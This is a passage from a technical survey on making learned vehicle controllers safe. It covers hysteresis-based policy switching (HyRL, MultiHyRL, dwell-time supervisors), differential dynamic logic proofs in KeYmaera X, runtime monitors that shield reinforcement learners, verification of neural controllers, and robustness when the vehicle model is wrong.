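De Priester and colleagues now build the regions from a curve rather than by backward simulation. The curve passes through the centre of the critical points, the centre of the obstacle and the target. Positions close to the curve, the critical points or the target belong to the overlap, and the rest belong to one side or the other. They label a grid of positions accordingly and use it to train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits boundaries between labelled examples. The SVM smooths the boundaries and can classify positions between the grid points. For a different obstacle, the controller rotates and rescales the coordinates around the target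 until the obstacle lies where the standard one did.

Each position initially belongs to the territory of the nearest obstacle. With this rule alone, noise could make λ chatter on the line between two territories, just as it makes a memoryless policy chatter in front of an obstacle. The researchers therefore enlarge the territories until neighbours overlap.

Retraining works much as in HyRL, except that leaving E₀ counts as a collision in the reward while π₀ trains, and likewise for π₁ and E₁. This trains each policy to stay on its own side but does not guarantee that it will.

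### What the tests cover

De Priester and colleagues tested MultiHyRL in the same two layouts, one with eight obstacles and one with ten, where noise had made the plain PPO policy stall. They used the same four noise settings: none, errors in position, errors in heading, and smaller errors in both. They chose the initial values of q and λ at random. MultiHyRL reached the target from every start shown in all eight combinations of layout and noise setting. Without noise, it usually took a slightly longer path than the PPO policy.

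MultiHyRL again reached the target from every start shown when the obstacles differed in size, under the same four noise settings. In another simulation, with position errors of 0.2 and moving obstacles slower than the vehicle, the PPO vehicle hit some of the moving obstacles and the MultiHyRL vehicle hit none. The two vehicles also played a simplified game of capture the flag, in which the PPO vehicle repeatedly got stuck and the MultiHyRL vehicle led six points to one by the last frame shown.

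These settings were favourable. The overhead image covers a square 2 units wide, and the main tests require gaps of more than 2√2 (about 2.8) units between obstacles, so the vehicle never sees two at once. This spacing rules out the narrow gap between two parked cars, where passing one on the right means passing the other on the left and the two decisions have to agree. The target must also be more than 1.4 units from any obstacle.

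The vehicle is also easy to control. It moves in a plane at a commanded speed between −1 and 1 and turns at a commanded rate. It responds to both commands immediately, without inertia or skidding, so it can stop or reverse within one reading. The car in the running example, by contrast, needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s.

Another weakness is that the partition is learned. The margin depends on the narrowest part of the overlap, and training an SVM does not guarantee a minimum width. Developers could measure this width fairly easily after training, though, because the partition depends on only two coordinates. The vehicle's heading is harder to handle. A vehicle facing directly away from the target must turn left or right, and de Priester and colleagues acknowledge that this is a separate topological obstruction. They suggest addressing it with the procedure from the circle, but MultiHyRL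 does not include this.

*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) provides some independent evidence that hysteresis steadies a learned policy. Its robot chooses actions from a table of learned values, and a hysteresis rule sometimes overrides the choice. Without this rule, the robot reversed its turning direction more often. But the comparison concerns smooth motion and does not test a stated level of sensor error.

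### A timer instead of a map

HyRL and MultiHyRL require the approximate locations of the critical points. De Priester and Sanfelice designed their 2025 supervisor for problems where these points are hard to find. It chooses among several policies that are already trained. For each policy π_q, it has a value function V_q, a network that estimates the return from following π_q from a given state. The supervisor first selects the policy with the highest value and must then keep it for a certain time, called the dwell time.

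The state of the hybrid system is (z, τ, q, δ), where z is the vehicle's state, τ a timer, q the number of the active policy and δ the current dwell time. During flow, the vehicle follows π_q and the timer runs. A jump occurs when τ has reached δ and some other policy has a higher value than π_q. The jump selects the policy with the highest value, resets τ to 0 and computes a new δ:

1. Starting from the measured state, simulate the selected policy on a noise-free model, up to a maximum time δ_max.
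2. At each predicted state χ(η), compare its value with those of the other policies.
3. Set δ to the first time η at which another policy p satisfies

(V_p(χ(η)) − V_q(χ(η))) / (|V_q(χ(η))| + c) ≥ μ,

or to δ_max if there is no such time.

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. With a threshold of μ = 0.1, the supervisor keeps the selected policy until it predicts that another will be better by about 10 per cent, or until δ_max has passed.

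The first test used the line with targets at −1 and 1, where plain value-based switching kept the vehicle near 0. With μ = 0.1 and δ_max = 0.5 seconds, the new supervisor brought the vehicle to a target from all the starting points shown, despite errors of 0.3 that changed sign at every reading. A vehicle that starts at 0 and moves at velocity 1 − z reaches 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39 in half a second, so an error of 0.3 can no longer make it appear to be on the other side of 0.

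An attacker could do better by timing the errors differently, which de Priester and Sanfelice do not examine. Suppose that the vehicle is at −0.245 when the supervisor is allowed to switch, and that an error of 0.3 makes the reading 0.055. The supervisor selects the target at 1. If the readings are then correct for half a second, the vehicle travels to about 0.245. An error of −0.3 at that moment makes the supervisor select −1, and the vehicle travels back. The attacker can repeat this indefinitely, so that the vehicle never reaches a target, even though it no longer chatters because it switches only twice a second.

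To rule this out, the dwell time must be long enough for the vehicle to move from −0.3 to 0.3, which takes ln(1.3/0.7) ≈ 0.62 seconds. The paper's guideline is only that the dwell time exceed the time the vehicle needs to travel ε at top speed, which here is 0.3 seconds at speed 1. Like the overlap, the dwell time must allow for the distance between two opposite errors.

A longer fixed dwell time is not always the answer, as a test with four targets in a plane suggests. De Priester and Sanfelice added ripples to the reward, so that the shortest path was not always the best and the regions where each policy had the highest value became irregular. They compared three supervisors, without noise and with errors of 0.1 along each axis:

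- The supervisor that always took the policy with the highest value chattered, from at least one starting point even without noise.
- A supervisor with a fixed dwell time, equal to the maximum that the new one used, handled most starting points but got trapped in one area, between regions near (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25).
- The new supervisor, with μ = 0.15 and δ_max = 0.5 seconds, reached a target from every starting point considered.

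The trap shows that a vehicle may never reach its destination even when rapid switching is prevented, because it can still move slowly back and forth between regions where different policies look best.

### Why the theorem does not cover obstacles

De Priester and Sanfelice prove a theorem about their supervisor. Its conclusion is that the vehicle converges to the set of targets from every starting state, and that the supervisor prevents chattering under some nonzero level of measurement noise. It assumes that

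- the vehicle model and all policies are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply their outputs change;
- the value functions are continuous;
- each policy, on its own, makes its target globally asymptotically stable;
- the value of each policy is highest at its target and falls as the distance from the target increases.

The proof of convergence uses V_q(target) − V_q(z), the value that the vehicle still has to gain. This quantity falls as the vehicle approaches its target and when the supervisor switches to a better policy. The decrease at a switch also requires the policies to have the same value at their respective targets. This is true when the reward there is zero, but only approximately true for learned value functions.

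The proof that the vehicle does not chatter relies on the prediction. Immediately after a switch, the selected policy has the highest value for the measured state, and it takes some time for another policy's value to exceed it by the fraction μ. The dwell time is therefore always positive, which rules out arbitrarily fast switching, but the theorem does not bound the error the vehicle can tolerate and still arrive.

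An obstacle violates the third assumption because it leaves a hole in the free space, and no continuous memoryless policy can then make the target globally asymptotically stable. The theorem therefore has no policies to apply to. The fourth assumption is doubtful too, since a position just behind an obstacle can be close to the target in a straight line but far from it by any safe route. None of the tests includes an obstacle. The supervisor might still work well as a switch between policies for the left and right sides, but each policy succeeds only on its own part of the space, and the theorem would need a new proof for that case.

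An argument against chattering exists for HyRL and MultiHyRL, but no theorem covers the trained vehicle. If the overlap is wide enough and each policy moves the vehicle away from the border, q cannot switch back and forth. The evidence that the vehicle then reaches the target and avoids the obstacle comes only from simulation.

A vehicle that sticks to its decision can still collide with an obstacle. Suppose it has settled on the left side and passes an obstacle at a distance of 0.15. If its reading is wrong by 0.2, it may steer into the obstacle without q changing. In MultiHyRL, only a penalty in the reward encourages the vehicle to keep its distance, and nobody has proved how much distance it keeps. However, each policy now faces a problem that a continuous policy can solve, so separate safety proofs for π₀ on E₀ and π₁ on E₁ are possible, at least in principle.

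### Proofs without learning

Control theorists have proved that hybrid controllers both avoid obstacles and reach the target, using policies designed by hand. One example is the work of Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, which deals with a single ball-shaped obstacle in two or more dimensions. The vehicle is a point at position x whose velocity the controller sets directly, the target is the origin, and the obstacle has its centre at c. A logic variable m selects one of three motions:

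- For m = 0, the velocity is −k₀x, which takes the vehicle straight to the target.
- For m = 1 and m = −1, the velocity is −k_m P(x)(x − p_m), where P(x) removes the part of a vector that points towards or away from c. The points p₁ and p₋₁ lie between the obstacle and the target, on opposite sides of the line that joins them.

In the last two modes, the velocity is perpendicular to x − c, so the rate of change of the squared distance ‖x − c‖² is zero. The vehicle moves around the obstacle at a constant distance, so it cannot hit it.

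The vehicle switches to avoidance inside a layer that Berkane and colleagues call a safety helmet, which covers the side of the obstacle facing away from the target. There, driving straight at the target would bring the vehicle closer to the obstacle. A second, thicker helmet determines when avoidance ends, and the difference between the two provides the hysteresis. In their three-dimensional example, the obstacle has a radius of 0.7, and the helmets extend to 0.8 and 0.901 from its centre.

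The controller needs two avoidance modes for the same reason that controlling a point on a circle requires two policies. In each mode, the vehicle would stop at some states on the line through c and p_m. Berkane and colleagues remove a cone around this line from the mode's flow set, and arrange the cones so that at least one mode is always available. They prove that the free space is forward invariant, that the target is globally asymptotically stable and that m changes at most three times.

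This proof assumes correct readings. The gap of 0.101 between the helmets can tolerate position errors of up to about 0.05, by the same calculation as for the overlap. With larger errors, the vehicle could leave avoidance too early and then re-enter it in the opposite direction.

Berkane and colleagues (2021) extend the design to any number of elliptical or ellipsoidal obstacles. A second logic variable records which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding, much like λ in MultiHyRL. The vehicle stays safe as long as the obstacles do not touch, since the designer can make the layers around them thin enough not to overlap. Guaranteeing arrival requires more space between the obstacles, because the detour around a long, flat obstacle may lead the vehicle to a second one, and the detour around that one may lead it back, so that it stays safe but never arrives. The researchers therefore add a spacing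 condition that ensures the vehicle has to avoid each obstacle at most once.

The guarantee is much stronger than any available for MultiHyRL, but it applies to a simpler vehicle that can immediately move in any direction, and the controller is given the position and shape of every obstacle. MultiHyRL steers a vehicle that can only move along its heading, and it gets its information about obstacles from an image. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) extends hybrid feedback beyond the simple point model. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) uses two overlapping parts, as HyRL does, for a vehicle that seeks the source of a signal, and proves that the vehicle gets close to the source and stays there.

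In *Deep Source-Seekers with Obstacle Avoidance*, Zhang, Ochoa and colleagues (2025) use neural networks to detect obstacles rather than to steer, which they leave to a hybrid controller. They switch between a fast network for clear conditions and one that works better in noise. They have tested the system only in simulation so far, and a guarantee for the controller does not help if both networks miss an obstacle.

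Another option is to keep the learned policy and put the hysteresis into a backup controller. In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026), a certified controller can take over from a learned policy and hand control back. It has one mode for aligning the vehicle and one for driving. In general form, its switching rule selects alignment when the size of the error e is at least e_out, selects driving when it is at most e_in, and keeps the current mode in between. The certified version also rules out switching from driving back to alignment before the vehicle reaches its goal, so noise cannot make it alternate between the two modes.

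## How can a safety proof about a model be carried over to a learning agent?

Hysteresis can stop a learned policy from wavering between two routes, but the evidence that the vehicle then avoids the obstacle comes only from simulations. The computer scientist André Platzer and his collaborators instead prove that a model of the vehicle never collides as long as its controller obeys certain rules, and then make the learning agent obey those rules. The proof does not depend on the neural network or the learning algorithm, so it still holds when developers change either.

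### A car written as a program

Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) describes a hybrid system as a short program, called a hybrid program. It has seven building blocks:

- x := e sets the variable x to the value of e.
- x := \* sets x to an arbitrary real number.
- ?Q lets the run continue if the formula Q is true, and aborts it otherwise.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} lets x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time during which Q stays true.
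- α; β runs α and then β.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α\* runs α any number of times, including zero.

The differential equation describes the flow of the hybrid system, Q is its flow set, and the assignments are its jumps. Several blocks allow more than one outcome so that one program can cover everything the real vehicle might do.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The same model describes the car in the running example if an obstacle replaces the end of the track. The car is at position x with speed v, and the obstacle is at position e, so the distance between them is d = e − x.

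Init ≡ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/2B ≤ e
Ctrl ≡ (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A)
Plant ≡ t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe ≡ x ≤ e

The symbol ∧ means "and". Init describes the permitted starting states. Ctrl is the controller, which may always brake but may accelerate only if the test after the question mark succeeds. Plant is the physical motion. It starts a clock t, and the condition t ≤ T means the controller must decide again within T seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps the car from rolling backwards.

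The claim to prove is

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe.

The arrow means "if … then", the star allows any number of rounds of deciding and moving, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore says that if the car starts in a state that satisfies Init, no possible run ends with the car past the front of the obstacle. A run may end at any moment, so the claim covers every moment, not only the moments of decision, and it has no time limit. For liveness claims, dL uses angle brackets, where ⟨α⟩P means that at least one run of α ends in a state where P is true.

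Aborted runs do not count, so if every test in a controller failed, the program would have no complete runs, and any claim about all its runs would be vacuously true. The car's controller avoids this because its braking option has no test.

### The invariant behind the proof

The proof uses the induction described earlier for invariant safe sets. In dL, it requires a loop invariant, which is a formula Inv with three properties:

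1. Init → Inv: it is true at the start.
2. Inv → Safe: wherever it is true, the car is safe.
3. Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv: if it is true before a round, it is still true after the round.

Feng and colleagues use Init itself as the invariant. Its important part is x + v²/2B ≤ e. Since v²/2B is the braking distance, this condition means that the car would stop at or before the obstacle if it braked fully now.

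The first property is immediate, and the second holds because a braking distance is never negative. For the third, let s = x + v²/2B be the stopping point. By the chain rule, s moves at the rate v + va/B = v(1 + a/B).

- If the car brakes, a = −B and the rate is zero. The stopping point stays where it is.
- If the car accelerates, a = A and the stopping point moves forward. After t seconds it is at x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B. This is greatest at t = T, where it equals the left side of the controller's test. If the test succeeds, s therefore stays at or before e for the whole interval.

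The states that satisfy Inv form an invariant safe set. The test for accelerating is also no stricter than necessary, because if it fails and the car accelerates for T seconds anyway, even full braking afterwards can't stop the car before it reaches the obstacle.

Platzer's group develops KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks such arguments by computer. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that its rules break the program into smaller parts. For example, one rule replaces [α ∪ β]P with [α]P ∧ [β]P. Eventually only statements of real arithmetic remain, which a decision procedure settles. A, B, T and e can remain symbols throughout, so one proof covers all cars that fit the model, even if their brakes differ.

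### What the envelope permits

In the running example, v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The car may accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B = 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m ≤ d.

| Distance at 10 m/s | What the model permits |
|---|---|
| 17.35 m or more | Accelerating or braking |
| From 10 m up to 17.35 m | Braking only |
| Less than 10 m | Braking, but too late to avoid a collision |

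If the car accelerates when it is exactly 17.35 m from the obstacle, half a second later it is moving at 11 m/s and is 12.1 m away, which is its braking distance at that speed.

The zone in which the car must brake is larger than physically necessary because the model allows only two actions. If the controller could also hold its speed, doing so would be safe at 5 + 10 = 15 m or more from the obstacle. Feng and colleagues give a version that lets the controller choose any acceleration between −B and A. In the running example, a car 12 m from the obstacle could then brake at about 2.8 m/s² for the next half second, instead of at 5 m/s². The set of permitted actions in each state is called the control envelope. A wider envelope gives the learner more freedom while keeping the same guarantee.

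If the obstacle is another moving car, the envelope must allow for anything that car might do. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves safety for a car in a single motorway lane with another car ahead of it or behind it. The other car may accelerate and brake freely within fixed limits, so the worst case for a car following it is full braking. Suppose the car ahead also travels at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². At full braking it stops in 6.25 m, so the gap the running example's car needs before it may accelerate shrinks from 17.35 to 11.1 m. The paper's proof also allows the reaction time and the braking force to vary from moment to moment, within bounds.

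### Two checks at run time

So far the proof applies only to Ctrl, not to a neural network. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method makes the proof usable for a network by deriving arithmetic formulas from the proved model that compare the values before and after a step. ModelPlex also proves that these formulas are correct. Fulton and Platzer use two of them in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*.

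The controller monitor checks whether Ctrl could have made the same decision. With a⁺ for the newly chosen acceleration, the monitor for the car is

a⁺ = −B ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e),

where ∨ means "or". It also requires that the decision leave the position and speed unchanged.

The model monitor checks whether the car then moved as Plant predicts. If t⁺ seconds have passed, and x⁺ and v⁺ are the new position and speed, it requires

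0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, v⁺ = v + at⁺ ≥ 0 and x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + at⁺²/2.

Suppose the car accelerates for half a second from a distance of 20 m. It should then be 14.75 m from the obstacle and travelling at 11 m/s. If it is travelling at 11.4 m/s because the road slopes downhill, the model monitor returns "false".

Both checks take the car only a few multiplications and comparisons as it drives, because the developers solved the differential equation and found the proof in advance.

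Monitors of this kind also work with full-scale driving software, at least in simulation. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied them to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The controller was conventional and followed a planned path rather than avoiding obstacles. Ishii proved in dL that a simplified vehicle stays within a narrow band around an arc to the next waypoint and has a suitable speed when it gets there. He then checked the proof's conditions on recordings from 163 driving tasks, each run in two simulators.

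With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the vehicle met all the conditions and reached its waypoint in 83.9 per cent of the recorded stretches in the simpler simulator, and in 77.3 per cent in the more detailed one. Whenever it met all the conditions, it reached the waypoint. This result is partly empirical, since the liveness proof shows only that some permitted sequence of accelerations leads to the waypoint. In the remaining stretches, the vehicle violated at least one condition, so the proof did not apply.

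### Learning inside the envelope

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer combined the two monitors with reinforcement learning in an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control (JSC). It can be wrapped around any learning method that chooses actions and updates itself from the results. Their listing has thirteen lines, the last two of which only close the loop and the procedure:

1. Line 1 takes the inputs, which include the set of all actions, the environment, the learning method and the two monitors.
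2. Lines 2 and 3 set both the previous and the current state to the starting state, and the last action to "do nothing".
3. Line 4 repeats the following steps until the run is over.
4. Line 5 uses the model monitor to check whether the last motion fits the model.
5. If it does, line 6 finds the actions that pass the controller monitor in the current state, and the learner chooses one of them.
6. If it does not, lines 7 and 8 let the learner choose from all actions.
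7. Line 9 saves the current state as the previous one.
8. Line 10 carries out the action and records the new state.
9. Line 11 updates the learner with the old state, the action and the new state.

The printed listing never replaces "do nothing" with the latest action, so line 5 would always check "do nothing". This is evidently a slip, since the paper's formal definition uses the latest action.

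Line 8 is the "speculative" part. If the car has just moved in a way that the model rules out, the safety guarantee lapses and the proof no longer justifies the list of safe actions, so Fulton and Platzer lift the restriction to that list.

The theorem assumes that the environment is accurately modelled, meaning that whenever Ctrl permits an action in some state, Plant could have produced the state that actually follows. Under this assumption, if Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe is proved, every state that the learner visits satisfies Safe.

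This follows by the same induction as before. The learner starts in a state that satisfies Init, and therefore Inv. As long as the motion fits the model, line 6 restricts the learner to actions that Ctrl permits. Because the model describes the environment accurately, a round of Ctrl and Plant could reach the next state, which therefore satisfies Inv again by the third property of the invariant.

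This argument does not depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions. A network with random weights is as safe as a fully trained one, so the guarantee holds from the first training step. After training, it holds as long as the controller monitor keeps filtering the actions. It does not necessarily hold for the learned policy alone, which may choose a forbidden action in a state it never encountered in training. Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to policies taken out of the training loop only if a fallback policy known to be safe is available.

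The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state exactly. If the car measures a distance of 17.4 m when the true distance is 17.2 m, the monitor permits acceleration, and the stopping point lies 0.15 m beyond the front of the obstacle. To tolerate such errors, developers have to include them in the model before proving it safe.

### What the guarded learner did

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing it. The follower could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the leader. It learned by Q-learning, using a table of estimated returns for each combination of state and action. After training, they ran the policy from every starting state except those in which even full braking would have led to a crash.

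| Starting states, after 100,000 training steps | JSC | Plain Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Follower crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Follower fell behind and lost the leader | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follower drove well | 473 | 72 |

The paper's text reports significantly fewer fall-behind states for JSC, but its table shows more than five times as many. If the table is right, JSC turned almost all the crashes into a different failure. Compared with plain Q-learning, it had 10,492 fewer crashes, 10,091 more cases of falling behind and only 401 more cases of good driving. With JSC, the car drove well from less than 4 per cent of the starting states.

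One might expect this from a guarantee that covers only safety. Fulton and Platzer remark that a controller could satisfy their model by always increasing the distance to the leader. The figures do not show how much of the falling behind was due to a conservative envelope and how much to a weak learner. Plain Q-learning could use every action and still drove well from only 0.6 per cent of the starting states, so the learner was probably a large part of the problem. The zero in the table is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment provides little evidence about how much the guarantee would reduce a competent driver's performance.

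Prebet and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They trained a neural network in a motorway simulator where the car in front rarely braked hard. When they made it brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though a crash was avoidable from every starting state. They tried two ways of enforcing the controller monitor. One replaces a forbidden action with braking, and the other, taken from JSC, uses the permitted action that the network rates highest. Neither version crashed, and both raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47, presumably because the car went on collecting rewards instead of crashing.

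The researchers had to make sure that "brake" meant the same in the simulator as in the proof. By default, the simulator's brake action lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. They chose a setting in which the action slows the car directly. They also had to relax the model monitor, because the simulated cars often moved in ways that the model did not allow.

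### Proving the trained network safe

A monitor has to run for as long as the vehicle does, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. The alternative is to prove, once training is over, that the network never chooses a forbidden action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to do this with an envelope that somebody has already proved safe. It is enough to check that the network satisfies

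Inv → controller monitor

for every possible input. In the running example, this means that whenever the car travels at 10 m/s and is between 10 and 17.35 m from the obstacle, the network must choose to brake, and likewise for all other speeds.

This condition involves only the network's inputs and outputs at a single moment, so checking it doesn't require simulating the network and the car together. The dL proof already covers the car's motion. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the car remains safe for an unlimited time with the network in place of Ctrl. Methods that analyse the network and the motion together usually guarantee safety for only a few seconds.

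Existing tools for analysing neural networks could not check the condition, because they accept only linear formulas, and braking distances contain v². Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a program that works in three steps:

1. It encloses each curved boundary between piecewise straight lines and divides the problem into linear parts.
2. It passes these to an existing tool, which returns every region of inputs where the network might violate the condition.
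3. It checks each region against the original curved formula, and discards those that only the straight-line approximation made look unsafe.

The last step is feasible because the network's neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output either zero or their input. Within each region, the whole network therefore reduces to a single linear function.

They applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which network is used. When the other aircraft was in level flight, they proved two of the eight cases safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of dangerous inputs. In one example, the advice changed from climb to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

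Prebet and colleagues found that the same kind of analysis can expose failures that tests miss. After the disappointing results with their first network, they trained a second one in traffic where the other cars often braked suddenly. It did not crash in 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car. The analysis then took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions of inputs where the network violated the condition. Starting the simulator from one point in each region produced 8,713 crashes behind a hard-braking car. In 40 of these cases the car would have crashed even with full braking, which contradicts the proof. The researchers traced this to the simulator's coarse time steps.

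They therefore had no network they could certify, and Teuber and colleagues also say that the current bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of networks that are actually safe. Size is another limit, because the largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, and in the worst case the effort grows exponentially with that number. The MultiHyRL policies are small, but they take an image as input, and the third step becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows.

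### What a proof costs

Checking a finished dL proof takes little time. KeYmaera X needs about 15 seconds and 21,068 steps to verify that the car in Prebet and colleagues' model never hits the one ahead. Finding the proof has traditionally taken the most work, because an expert has to supply the invariant and guide the prover. Proofs also need maintenance. Ishii had to redo an existing one because it relied on commands that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer.

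Such proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the proofs. GPT-5 proposes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. Its mistakes waste time but do not compromise the result, because KeYmaera X accepts only valid steps.

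The tests covered five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 solved all five, while KeYmaera X's own automation solved none. The cooling system had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 proved it twice, in 47 minutes for $6.90 and in 40 minutes for $5.80. It solved only two of the five problems when it received a full list of its failed attempts instead of summaries. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so such proofs probably cost less now.

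Computers can also help to find the envelope. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch of the controller that lists the possible actions but leaves their tests blank, then fills in the blanks with conditions that are provably safe and as permissive as possible. For the car, the blank would be the test that gives 17.35 m. The 2026 system of Kabra and colleagues also found envelopes for four of its five problems, with a budget of ten dollars per problem.

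Hellwig and colleagues use a fast numerical program to compute the envelope and dL to certify the result. The difficult step is to prove that one many-sided shape lies inside another. KeYmaera X's general decision procedure is too slow for this when the shapes have ten or twenty defining directions, so the numerical program also supplies a matrix that expresses the inner shape in terms of the outer one. KeYmaera X then only has to check arithmetic with that matrix. Hellwig and colleagues have applied the approach to two small systems, a mass moving along a line and a model of a jet engine. For both, they checked the last step by looking at a plot, although their theorem would allow a formal proof.

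Even with this automation, developers still have to choose what to prove. KeYmaera X can confirm that x ≤ e follows from the model, but this formula allows the car to stop with its bumper touching the obstacle. Developers who want a gap of one metre have to write it into the formula.

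## What is left of the proof when the model is wrong or incomplete?

In the earlier example, the car accelerates for half a second from 20 m away, but on a downhill road it reaches 11.4 m/s instead of 11 m/s. The model monitor detects the mismatch too late to prevent a collision. The slope adds 0.8 m/s² to the car's acceleration and takes the same amount away from its braking, which leaves a deceleration of only 4.2 m/s². The car needs 15.47 m to stop but has only 14.65 m left, so it hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s even if it brakes fully at once.

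This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an accurate model. Researchers have tried to weaken that assumption by proving safety for several models at once, for a continuous range of models, and for cases where a camera only estimates positions.

### After the model monitor reports a mismatch

In Justified Speculative Control (JSC), the learner may now choose any action until the motion fits the model again. On the downhill road, if the learner accelerates for another half second before braking, the car hits the obstacle at 9.6 m/s instead of 2.6 m/s.

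Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when the model is wrong by adding a fault to their cruise-control simulation that had a 5 per cent chance of shifting the relative position of the two cars by 2 units. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the JSC policy crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the 12,848 starting states. Plain Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the JSC crashes to the injected faults.

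The small numbers are encouraging, but the JSC car was as overcautious as in the test without faults. After the longest training, it fell behind from 12,359 starting states, and a car that falls behind usually has room to lose 2 units of distance.

In a variant, the learner receives a reward for bringing the car back to states that the model describes. With this reward, the number of crashing states fell from 3 to 2 at an error rate of 5 per cent, from 18 to 16 at 25 per cent, and from 41 to 34 at 50 per cent. Each setting has only one count, so even the difference of seven could easily be chance. Neither version has a theorem that guarantees safety after a mismatch.

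### Several candidate models

A year later, Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single model with a finite set of candidates, each with its own proof and monitors. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Discard every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last motion.
2. Find the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates permit.
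3. Let the learner choose one of these actions, carry it out and update the learner.

For the car, one candidate model might be a level road and another the downhill slope. On the slope, the car needs at least 5.35 + 15.47 = 20.82 m of room to be allowed to accelerate. While both candidates remain, the car must satisfy the stricter one, so at 20 m it has to brake. Half a second later, its speed is 7.5 m/s if the road is level and 7.9 m/s if it slopes. Measuring the speed therefore eliminates one candidate, and if the road is level, the car may use the wider envelope from then on.

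The safety theorem assumes that one candidate model is accurate. The observed motion always fits that model, so the algorithm never discards it. Every action the learner takes therefore passes that model's controller monitor, and the original proof applies.

The theorem also assumes that the remaining candidates always have a safe action in common. This assumption can fail when the candidates require opposite reactions. If an approaching aircraft climbs in one candidate and dives in the other, the manoeuvre that is safe in the first may cause a collision in the second.

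If two candidate models differ only in how well the brakes work, they predict the same motion when the car accelerates, so the car has to brake to reveal which is right. An active version of the algorithm therefore sometimes requires a safe action that would rule out a candidate. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually discards every wrong model, with probability 1, if every state offers such an action for each wrong model.

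The candidates come from transformations that change a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. In a cruise-control test, the follower's acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that stayed constant within each episode. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for JSC, and earned more reward. In a second test, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step into the road.

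The method has two weaknesses that these tests do not reveal. If no candidate model is accurate, the algorithm may discard them all. Every action then passes step 2, because no monitor remains to block it, and the learner is as unconstrained as it is in JSC after a mismatch. The algorithm also discards a candidate after a single mismatch, so one faulty speed reading could eliminate the accurate model.

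### A range of models with adjustable bounds

Feng and colleagues allow for a continuous range of models and for noisy measurements. Their method, adaptive shielding, starts with cautious bounds on what is unknown about the vehicle and tightens them as measurements arrive.

Their introductory example is a train whose response to the controls is uncertain. The controller commands an acceleration u between −B and A, and the train actually accelerates at

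a = θu + φ.

The unknown θ describes how strongly the train responds, and the unknown φ is a constant push, such as that of a slope. The shield stores three numbers, θ_min ≤ θ, θ_max ≥ θ and φ_max ≥ φ. Full braking is then certain to achieve at least b = θ_min·B − φ_max. A command to accelerate at u produces at most a_max = θ_max·u + φ_max, so the shield permits it only if the distance to the end of the track is at least

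vT + a_max·T²/2 + (v + a_max·T)²/2b.

For a braking command the worst case is a weak response, so θ_min has to take the place of θ_max in a_max.

This is the earlier test with the worst case filled in. For the car in the running example, which wants to accelerate at u = 2 m/s² from 10 m/s, the required distance depends on the bounds as follows:

| What the shield knows | Certain braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) |
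|---|---|---|
| θ between 0.6 and 1.4, φ at most 0.5 | 2.5 | 32.56 |
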